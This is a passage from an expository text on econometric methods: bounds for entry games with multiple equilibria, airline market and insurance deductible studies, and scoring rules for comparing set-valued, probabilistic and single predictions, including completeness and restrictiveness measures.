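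Neither amount can therefore exceed 5.8, and since their product is 16, neither can be below about 2.8. Assuming a tie-breaking rule for the towns where either firm could open alone gives exact answers:

| Which firm opens when either could | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 2.8 to 5.8 | 2.8 to 5.8 |
| Each opens half the time | 4 | 4 |
| Always firm 1 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Always firm 2 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

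All three rules fit the data perfectly, but they lead to different conclusions about which firm suffers more from competition. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) makes the same point about a similar game, in which different payoffs can produce identical data if the equilibrium selection rule also differs.

Some shares would still contradict the model. If both firms were still in 4 per cent of towns and neither in 25 per cent, but firm 1 were alone in 48 per cent and firm 2 alone in 23 per cent, no values of $r_1$ and $r_2$ would fit under any tie-breaking rule. The model could explain firm 1 being alone in at most 46 per cent of towns.

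### From one outcome to several

Econometricians long treated a model with several equilibria as defective, because they required each set of costs and payoffs to produce exactly one outcome. In a game like this one, they would have to assume that at least one firm's entry doesn't affect the other's profits, which rules out the interaction they wanted to study. Some researchers therefore predicted only the number of firms, which is the same in both equilibria of the middle cell. Others assumed a rule that selects one equilibrium. Steven Berry, for example, tried one rule in which incumbents move first and another in which the most profitable firm moves first.

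In *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, Jovanovic (1989) considered a model in which all players have the same preferences. He showed that the data may narrow down the payoffs without determining them, as Molinari (2020) recounts in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*.

In 2003 Elie Tamer distinguished an incoherent model, which for some costs predicts no outcome, from an incomplete one, which allows several without determining which will occur. The two-firm game is incomplete but not incoherent. Tamer showed that it limits the probability of each outcome, and found conditions under which the data determine the payoffs exactly. For example, suppose that in some towns firm 2 gets free premises and so always opens, while firm 1's costs are unaffected. Firm 1 then opens exactly when its cost is below $r_1$, so $r_1$ can be inferred from the share of those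 towns in which it opens.

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, turned the limits into a practical method for games with more firms, whose effects on each other can differ. An outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is one of the equilibria. Their method requires no assumption about how firms select an equilibrium, which may differ from market to market.

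### Which airlines fly where

Ciliberto and Tamer applied the method to 2,742 airline markets in the United States in 2001, where a market is a trip between two airports. They treated American, Delta, United and Southwest individually and grouped the others into medium-sized airlines and small low-cost carriers. To calculate the limits for a given set of payoffs, they simulated the unobserved part of each airline's profits many times and each time found every equilibrium in which no airline randomises. An outcome counted towards both its lower and upper limits if it was the only equilibrium, and only towards its upper limit if it was one of several.

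They first assumed, as Berry had, that every airline reduces its rivals' profits by the same amount, and then let the amount depend on which airline enters.

| | Same effect for every airline | Effect depends on the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Markets whose equilibria differ in which airlines enter | 83.7% | 95.1% |
| Markets whose equilibria differ in how many airlines enter | 0% | 52.3% |
| Markets where the observed outcome was a predicted equilibrium | 32.8% | 32.6% |

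When airlines differ, predicting only the number of entrants no longer avoids the problem, because even that number is often uncertain. One large airline might keep two small ones out, or the two small ones might enter and keep the large one out.

The last row of the table is less encouraging. Ciliberto and Tamer counted a prediction as correct if any of the model's equilibria matched the airlines that served the market, which is a generous standard when there are several. The model was still right in only about a third of markets, though there were 64 possible combinations of airlines.

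The estimates suggest that airlines affect one another differently. On the model's profit scale, American's entry changed its rivals' profits by between −10.9 and −8.8, while a small low-cost carrier's entry changed its rivals' profits by between −19.6 and −14.6. These intervals allow for both sampling error and the unknown selection of equilibria. But the difference depends on what else the model includes. When Ciliberto and Tamer left out how many routes each airline already served from the two airports, the intervals for American and the low-cost carriers overlapped almost completely.

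They also simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that restricted flights from Dallas Love airport mainly to nearby states. They predicted that, across 93 markets from that airport, the share with no airline would fall by about 64 per cent. They could give a single figure for each set of payoffs because, when entry hurts rivals, "no airline enters" is never one of several equilibria. "Neither opens" has a single probability in the example with two shops for the same reason. They gave only upper limits for individual airlines, about 47 per cent of the new markets for Southwest and about 46 per cent for American.

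The predicted drop in markets with no airline was similar in all three versions of the model, ranging from 57 to 74 per cent when allowing for every set of payoffs in the estimates. The upper limit for small low-cost carriers varied much more, at 38 per cent in two versions and 85 per cent in the third. After Congress partly repealed the law in 2006, Southwest began selling connecting or one-stop trips from Dallas Love to 43 cities outside the restricted area. This supports the predicted direction of the change but not its size.

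Ciliberto and Tamer's limits apply to one outcome at a time. Molinari explains that these limits capture everything the model implies when there are two firms, but not always when there are more. Artstein's inequalities, which apply to groups of outcomes, capture everything in both cases. *Set-Valued Control Functions* (2024) credits Galichon and Henry (2011) with introducing them to this area of econometrics. With 64 possible outcomes, there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ groups to check, so researchers need ways to discard redundant inequalities. Using only some of the inequalities never excludes payoffs that the full set would allow, but the resulting bounds may be wider than necessary.

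### Insurance buyers who may not have seen every option

Lists can also arise because the analyst does not know the menu. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 111,890 American households that bought car collision insurance between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the amount of any damage it must cover itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. A lower deductible meant a higher premium. The researchers knew each household's prices and estimated its chance of making a claim, but they did not know which deductibles it had considered. A sales agent might have quoted only some of them, or a household short of savings might have ignored the highest.

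Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that every household considered at least three of the five deductibles and chose the best of those. A household could therefore have overlooked at most two, so it must have chosen one of its three favourites. Those three make up its list, and they depend on its risk aversion. For instance, the share of similar households that chose $100 or $200 cannot exceed the share with at least one of those deductibles among their three favourites. The researchers used Artstein's inequalities to find every distribution of risk aversion that met all such limits. They allowed the deductibles a household considered to be related to its risk aversion.

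The minimum of three matters because, if households might have considered only the deductible they bought, every list would contain all five deductibles and no choice could contradict the model.

The table expresses the results in dollars for a household that faces a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000, an average loss of $100. It shows how much more than $100 the household would pay to avoid the risk if it had the average level of risk aversion. Each range is a 95 per cent confidence interval.

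| Assumption about the deductibles that households considered | Extra payment |
|---|---|
| At least three, with no further restriction | $62 to $307 |
| Every group of the same size is equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| Each deductible has its own chance of being considered | $211 to $216 |

The two narrow ranges also assume that what households considered was unrelated to their risk aversion. The two ranges do not overlap, although both come from the same households and lie within the wide range.

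The wider bounds can still show that an assumption is wrong. If every group of the same size is equally likely, a household at the 25th percentile of risk aversion would pay an extra $86 to $88. Without that assumption, the bounds are $0 to $78, so Barseghyan and colleagues reject the assumption. The $0 lower bound also means that at least a quarter of households could have been almost indifferent to risk, whereas earlier studies that assumed everyone had considered every deductible often found implausibly high risk aversion.

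Barseghyan and colleagues then added the assumption that, among households with the same observed characteristics, the number of deductibles a household considered was unrelated to its risk aversion. They estimated that at most 24 per cent of households could have considered all five deductibles.

Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 cost every household the same as lowering it from $200 to $100, but saved only half as much after an accident. Anyone willing to pay for the smaller saving should have been willing to pay for the larger one too. At reasonable levels of risk aversion, $200 was almost never the best of the five deductibles, yet 15.2 per cent of households chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. A household could reasonably choose $200 if it had not considered whichever of $100 or $250 was better for it.

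This is strong evidence against the joint assumption that households considered every deductible and maximised expected utility, but weaker evidence about which part is wrong, because some households may have considered all five deductibles and misjudged them. The bounds on risk aversion are also sensitive to mistakes. When the researchers added random shocks to the value of each deductible, small shocks barely changed the bounds on average risk aversion, but once the shocks were half as large as the typical price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the data were consistent with every household being indifferent to risk.

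### Bounds or a single number

A researcher who assumes a tie-breaking probability gets a single estimate instead of a range. For the canteen, assuming that tied diners split evenly turns a range of 50 to 80 per cent into exactly 65 per cent. That figure is only as credible as the even split, and surveying more diners about their tastes would not make the split more credible. Molinari warns that the rule a researcher chooses can really affect the results, and that theory and data may both fail to show which rule is right.

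Researchers can instead estimate the tie-breaking probabilities along with the payoffs. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) does this for entry by low-cost and other airlines, letting the probabilities differ between kinds of market. The data could not determine the probabilities for two kinds of market, probably because there were few markets of those kinds. Researchers can also check an assumed rule against the bounds, as Barseghyan and colleagues did. A rule whose estimates fall outside the bounds must be wrong if the rest of the model is right, but many rules that are incompatible with each other may give estimates inside them.

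Whether a wide range is enough to make a decision depends on the decision. If the cook will drop a unless at least 40 per cent of diners take it, he can keep it, because its share is at least 50 per cent. If he needs 60 per cent, the bounds don't tell him whether to keep it. Now suppose he expects 100 diners and wants each to get one of her best dishes. If tied diners may all take the same dish before the others arrive, he needs 80 portions of a and 50 of b, and will throw 30 away. If he can ask tied diners to wait and take what is left, 100 portions are enough, as long as 50 to 80 of them are a.

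An insurer might similarly ask whether a household with average risk aversion would pay $250 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000. That price is $150 above the average loss of $100. The household would pay it under the estimate of $211 to $216 above the average loss, but not under the estimate of $115 to $117. The bounds of $62 to $307 allow either answer. At a price of $150, which is $50 above the average loss, the household would pay under both estimates and anywhere within the bounds.

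The insurer still has to set a price, and it may reasonably use its best guess about which deductibles people considered. But a single estimate would not show that the answer at $250 depends on that guess rather than on the choices of 111,890 households. Barseghyan and colleagues recommend collecting data on what people consider. An insurer could start by recording which deductibles its agents quote.

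## How can a list, a probability and a single guess be scored on the same data?

Over the canteen diner's twenty lunches (14 of a, 5 of b and 1 of c), the list {a, b} was right on 19 days and the single guess a on 14. Their hit rates, the shares of days on which they were right, are 0.95 and 0.70. A list of all three dishes would score best, with a hit rate of 1 whatever she eats. Hildebrand and colleagues point out that such a prediction can never be wrong and is therefore scientifically worthless. A useful score must also account for how much a prediction allows.

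### Hit rate minus area

Selten's measure of predictive success subtracts the area from the hit rate. If $r$ is the hit rate and $A$ the area, the score is

$$m=r-A$$

Selten and Krischker introduced this measure in 1983 to compare theories about experiments in which players form coalitions and divide what they earn. For a single lunch, each dish makes up a third of the possible outcomes. The table also gives two rival measures that Selten examined.

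| Prediction | Hit rate | Area | $r-A$ | $r/A$ | $(r-A)/(1-A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 2.10 | 0.55 |
| {a, b} | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 1.43 | 0.85 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |

A list of every dish now scores zero. If the diner picked dishes at random, any other list would also score zero on average, because its hit rate would equal its area.

Selten proved two theorems in favour of $r-A$. One set of axioms leads to $r-A$ or an increasing function of it, which settles how theories rank but not by how much they differ. Another set leads to $r-A$ itself, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Three requirements are enough to reach the second result:

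1. A hit rate of 1 with an area of 0 scores higher than a hit rate of 0 with an area of 1.
2. A theory that allows nothing and is never right scores the same as one that allows everything and is never wrong.
3. If an analyst pools two sets of data, the score for the pooled hit rate and area is the weighted average of the two separate scores.

The third requirement makes the score a linear function, $k_0+k_1r+k_2A$. The second requirement implies that $k_1+k_2=0$, and the first implies that $k_1$ is positive. The score is therefore $k_0+k_1(r-A)$.

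The averaging requirement does the most to single out Selten's measure, because neither rival meets it. Suppose a theory has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 0.5 on one menu, and a hit rate of 0.5 and an area of 0.1 on another with equally many observations. Pooling the data gives a hit rate of 0.75 and an area of 0.3. Selten's measure is 0.5 on the first menu and 0.4 on the second, which average 0.45, and the pooled data give the same score, $0.75-0.3=0.45$. The ratio $r/A$ is 2 on the first menu and 5 on the second, which average 3.5, but the pooled data give 2.5. Averaging is convenient when menus differ, but someone who cares mainly about avoiding errors could reasonably give it up.

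Hildebrand and colleagues propose another measure, which compares a prediction's error rate with the rate it would have if the analyst assigned the same predictions to cases at random. In their Dutch data, the strict monetarist theory was wrong in 29 per cent of years, compared with 58 per cent under random assignment. The looser version was wrong in 17 per cent, compared with 34 per cent. Each theory therefore removes about half the errors expected under random assignment, and the looser theory's advantage almost disappears. The measure cannot distinguish {a} from {a, b} on the diner's twenty lunches, because they all came from the same menu. Assigning the predictions at random changes nothing, so both score zero.

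### Why the single guess beats the list

Adding b to the single guess gave 5 more correct predictions out of 20 lunches, raising the hit rate by 0.25. It also raised the area by 1/3, equivalent to 6⅔ lunches, so $r-A$ fell. In general, adding an option raises $r-A$ only if the agent chooses it more often than the average option on the menu. Dish b's share of 25 per cent is below the average of 33 per cent.

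The ratio $r/A$ favors short lists and is highest for one that contains only the most popular option. The ratio $(r-A)/(1-A)$ favors long lists and is highest for one that leaves out only the least popular option, which is why it ranks {a, b} above {a}. Selten's measure favors lists between these extremes.

Whether the single guess should win depends on what the list is for. If a cook wants a short forecast and each extra dish on it inconveniences him equally, the measure gives a sensible answer, provided that a third of a lunch per day is the right penalty. But if the list is meant to contain the dishes that the diner finds equally good, the answer is misleading. She could be indifferent between a and b and usually take a out of habit. A list of both would then be correct, but the measure would still penalise it for including b.

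The scores also depend on how the analyst counts outcomes. Suppose the canteen adds a fourth dish that she never takes, and her choices stay the same. The areas fall to 1/2 for the list and 1/4 for the single guess, and both predictions score 0.45. With a fifth such dish, the list scores 0.55 and the single guess 0.50. This seems a defect when the set of possible outcomes depends partly on how they are described, as with dishes that differ only in their sauce.

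Twenty lunches are also too few to establish a winner. The single guess leads the list by 0.08, which is a third minus b's share. If the lunches are independent, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for that lead runs from −0.11 to 0.27. If she had taken b instead of a on two days, the list would have come out ahead.

### Scoring probabilities

*A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success* distinguishes two basic ways to assess how well a theory fits: measures such as Selten's for deterministic theories, and measures such as likelihood for theories that give probabilities. Log loss belongs to the second group. It is the average, over all lunches, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the dish the diner chose.

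The logit rule with a precision of 1 gave a and b a probability of 0.468 each and c a probability of 0.063. Its log loss is

$$-\tfrac{19}{20}\ln 0.468-\tfrac{1}{20}\ln 0.063\approx 0.86$$

A model that gives each dish a probability of one third has a log loss of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Lower is better, so the logit rule does better than this model. No fixed set of probabilities could have scored below 0.75, which is the loss from giving each dish a probability equal to the share of the time she actually chose it.

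To score the list in the same way, the analyst has to turn it into probabilities. If she reads {a, b} as a probability of one half each for a and b, c gets a probability of zero, as it would under any other split between a and b. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the one day the agent chose c for lunch makes the loss infinite, however well the list did on the other nineteen days.

She could allow for mistakes by giving c a small probability and dividing the rest equally. The loss is 0.86 if c gets 5 per cent, almost the same as for the logit rule. It rises to 1.00 if c gets 0.1 per cent, and to 1.35 if c gets one in a million, which is worse than equal thirds. The list's score then depends heavily on an allowance for error that the list doesn't specify.

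A quadratic score avoids infinite losses. The analyst writes 1 for the dish the diner took and 0 for the others, subtracts the predicted probabilities, and adds up the squared differences. The average over all lunches is the Brier score. A similar measure, squared L2 error, compares the predicted probabilities with the observed shares instead of with the choice at each lunch.

| Probabilities of a, b and c | Log loss | Brier score | Squared L2 error |
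|---|---|---|---|
| Observed shares (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.75 | 0.445 | 0 |
| Logit rule (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) | 0.86 | 0.547 | 0.102 |
| {a, b} as equal odds (0.5, 0.5, 0) | infinite | 0.550 | 0.105 |
| Always a (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.600 | 0.155 |
| Equal thirds | 1.10 | 0.667 | 0.222 |

On both quadratic scores, the list does nearly as well as the logit rule and beats the single guess, reversing Selten's ranking. But this result depends on giving a and b equal odds as much as on the list itself. The squared L2 error of {a, b} ranges from 0.004 to 1.055, depending on how the analyst divides the probability between a and b. Similarly, if the analyst converts the logit rule into a list, its Selten score depends on which dishes are kept. The score is 0 if the list keeps every dish with a positive probability and 0.28 if it keeps only the most probable dishes.

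### Which loss function?

The quadratic score began as a way to reward experts for reporting their probabilities honestly. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, Selten (1998) recommended it for comparing probabilistic theories in experiments and showed that four properties determine it up to the choice of zero and unit.

d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, start from the needs of researchers whose models are simple enough to interpret and therefore never exactly right. Such researchers need to compare wrong predictions sensibly, as well as to recognise a perfect one. They propose five axioms:

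1. If one prediction is at least as close to the observed shares as another for every option, strictly closer for some, and never overshoots them, it has a lower loss.
2. The same holds for expected loss on future data, with the true probabilities in place of the observed shares.
3. The loss depends only on the observed shares, so collecting twice as many observations with the same shares does not change it.
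4. If a new set of data of the same size has shares that are closer to a fixed prediction in this way, the loss falls.
5. A prediction that matches the observed shares exactly has a loss of zero.

Log loss violates the first axiom. Suppose one model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another predicts b every day. The first is far closer to the diner's record, but both have infinite loss because the diner chose c at one lunch and both models gave it zero probability.

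The Brier score meets the first three axioms but not the last two. A model that predicts exactly the observed shares has a Brier score of 0.445 on the diner's record. If she then eats *a* for twenty days running, the same model scores 0.155. The score improves because the new data are easier to predict, even though the model's predictions are now worse. Squared L2 error correctly rises from 0 to 0.155.

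Error rate is the average probability that a model gave to dishes the diner did not take. It violates every axiom except the third. Always predicting option a has an error rate of 0.30, while predicting the observed shares has an error rate of 0.445. Always predicting the most popular option minimizes the error rate, however often the agent takes something else.

D'Eon and colleagues compare seven losses. Of these, only squared L2 error satisfies all five axioms, though they show that a family of less familiar losses also does. They don't object to fitting a model with the Brier score. On any one set of data, the Brier score differs from squared L2 error by a constant (0.445 for the diner), so the two always rank models in the same order.

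d'Eon and colleagues argue that log loss is not justified merely because likelihood is the standard basis for statistical inference. The usual argument for likelihood, they say, assumes that one of the candidate models is true, which is rarely so for simple models of behaviour. They also object to adding small probabilities to avoid infinite losses, because the analyst then evaluates a different model with an extra parameter.

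Their case for squared L2 error is persuasive for comparing approximate models. But someone who claims that the diner will never take c should get an infinite loss if the diner takes it even once, because that refutes the claim. Squared L2 error instead measures how far off the claim was.

### When a whole household is one observation

The scores so far treat each lunch as a separate observation, but in a revealed preference test, a household's whole record passes or fails. A high pass rate on a test such as GARP could mean that the theory is good or that the test is easy. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, separate the two using Selten's measure, with the share of households that pass as the hit rate and the share of possible records that would pass as the area.

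The two purchases that violated GARP earlier show how large the area can be. The shopper spent 5 on each occasion, at prices of 1 and 2 and then of 2 and 1. Suppose she had picked a random point on each budget line. Each basket would have had a 1/3 chance of being affordable on the other occasion. Her choices would violate GARP only if both baskets were, which has a probability of 1/9, so the area is 8/9. If 95 per cent of shoppers passed this test, the score would be only $0.95-0.89=0.06$.

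If she had 12 to spend on the second occasion instead of 5, the two budget lines would not cross, so no pair of purchases could violate GARP. Even a pass rate of 100 per cent would then score zero. The same problem arises with data on real households when their spending changes much more than relative prices do.

Beatty and Crawford applied the method to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They concluded that taking the area into account can radically change how well economic theory seems to perform.

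Sampling error matters here too. In quarterly data on 671 Spanish households between 1985 and 1997, with at most eight quarters per household, only one of four models of spending had a score whose 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. In that model, past smoking builds up a habit that gradually wears off. The other three were ordinary utility maximisation, a model of planning over time and a simpler model of habit. The intervals are unreliable with small samples, and simulations suggest that about 250 households are needed.

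The area also depends on what the analyst means by a random record. In *Empirical Revealed Preference*, Crawford and De Rock (2013) write that most researchers follow Bronars (1987) in drawing purchases uniformly from each budget line. Andreoni and colleagues instead draw from the choices that people actually made, which is more realistic. Crawford and De Rock add that other axioms would lead to other ways of combining the pass rate with the difficulty of the test.

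Boccardi objects that Beatty and Crawford's measure ignores how the observed choices affect an analyst's ability to detect irrational behaviour. Two households with the same budgets have the same area, even if one came close to violating GARP and the other did not. Andreoni and colleagues' power index addresses this by measuring how much a household's budgets would have to change before its choices violated GARP.

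### Completeness: how much of what could be predicted?

A low score may mean that the model is poor, or that nobody could predict much from the available information. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories (2019)* separates these cases by comparing a model's error with that of a naive baseline and with the lowest error that any model could achieve from the same information:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{baseline error}-\text{model error}}{\text{baseline error}-\text{lowest possible error}}$$

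For the diner, equal thirds can serve as the baseline and the observed shares as the best possible prediction. The logit rule's completeness is then $(1.10-0.86)/(1.10-0.75)$, or about 68 per cent, on log loss and 54 per cent on squared L2 error, so the choice of loss still matters. d'Eon and colleagues recommend calculating completeness from a loss that satisfies their first two axioms. Twenty lunches give only a rough estimate of the lowest possible error, because the observed shares fit these lunches better than they would fit her next twenty.

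*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains how researchers estimate that lowest error. If an experiment has many answers to each question, they can use the best prediction for each question. Otherwise, they can use a flexible machine-learning model as a stand-in and test it on data it was not fitted to.

In one case that Liang describes, Hirasawa and colleagues studied people playing the same game repeatedly and found that a leading model of learning was only about 30 per cent complete. They used a machine-learning model to find that players sorted their actions into two classes and tended not to repeat actions from the same class. Adding this pattern to the learning model made it as accurate as the best machine-learning model. If the original model had been nearly complete, they would have had to measure something new about the players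 or the game to predict much better.

### Restrictiveness: would the model have fitted anything?

A model can be nearly complete simply because it is flexible. If the analyst can choose the utilities freely, a logit rule can match any positive shares of a, b and c exactly, so its completeness is 100 per cent on the diner's lunches and would be the same on almost any other record.

Selten's area could reveal this problem, but Liang gives two reasons for wanting another measure. For many models, nobody knows which data sets they can fit exactly. Area also doesn't depend on how the permitted outcomes are arranged. Suppose a model predicts two numbers between 0 and 1. If it requires the second to be larger than the first, it allows half of all possible pairs. A model that allows every other square of a fine chessboard also allows half, but every pair is in or near a square it allows, and there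 is no clear regularity in what it allows.

In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure how closely a model can approximate random data. They generate many artificial data sets, find the model's best fit to each, and compare its errors with those of a naive baseline. In the form Liang describes, restrictiveness is the model's average error divided by the baseline's. A score of 0 means the model fits every data set exactly, and 1 means it fits random data no better than the baseline does.

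Suppose the analyst fixes the utilities in the diner's logit rule at 10, 10 and 8 and chooses only the precision. If every combination of shares for a, b and c is equally likely, the average squared L2 error is 0.133 for the logit rule and 0.167 for equal thirds. Restrictiveness is the ratio of these errors, about 0.80.

| Logit rule | Completeness on the diner's lunches | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
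| Utilities fixed, precision free | 54% | 0.80 |
| Utilities free | 100% | 0 |

The first version fits the diner's choices much better than it fits random shares, so its moderate fit is some evidence for its utilities. The second version's perfect fit provides no evidence.

The same comparison changed how Fudenberg and colleagues interpreted prospect theory, in which people overweight some probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. Their version has only three free parameters and predicts almost as well as possible how much money people consider equivalent to a simple lottery. But Liang reports that its restrictiveness for lotteries with two outcomes is only 0.28, so its success there could reflect flexibility. A good fit to lotteries with more outcomes, where the theory is more restrictive, would be better evidence for it.

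The results for games were more encouraging. Across 466 games with three actions for each player, the cognitive hierarchy model fitted most artificial data poorly but real choices much better. An even simpler model, which assumes that people give a logit response to an opponent who chooses at random, fitted the artificial data less well and the real choices better.

Restrictiveness also depends on which artificial data the analyst considers reasonable. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity (2024)* applies the measure to models of choice between pairs of options, using 1,000 artificial data sets. In every data set, people choose a clearly better option at least half the time, and improving an option never makes them choose it less often. Without such limits, a model could seem restrictive just because it rules out behaviour that nobody expects.

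*Model Complexity and Restrictiveness (2026)* connects restrictiveness to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model can fit pure noise. If the artificial data are close to random plus and minus signs and the analyst measures fit by correlation, a version of restrictiveness is almost exactly one minus this complexity.

Completeness, as defined so far, scores a model at its best-fitting parameters, even if nobody would have guessed them in advance. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories (2026)* proposes a version for theories that also assign a probability to each parameter value. Suppose one economist is almost certain that the diner's precision is about 1 and another that it is about 0.1, though neither rules out other values. If the precision can be fitted to her lunches afterwards, both theories are 54 per cent complete. If the theories are scored on what each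 economist expected beforehand, the first stays close to 54 per cent, but the second falls to about 15 per cent.
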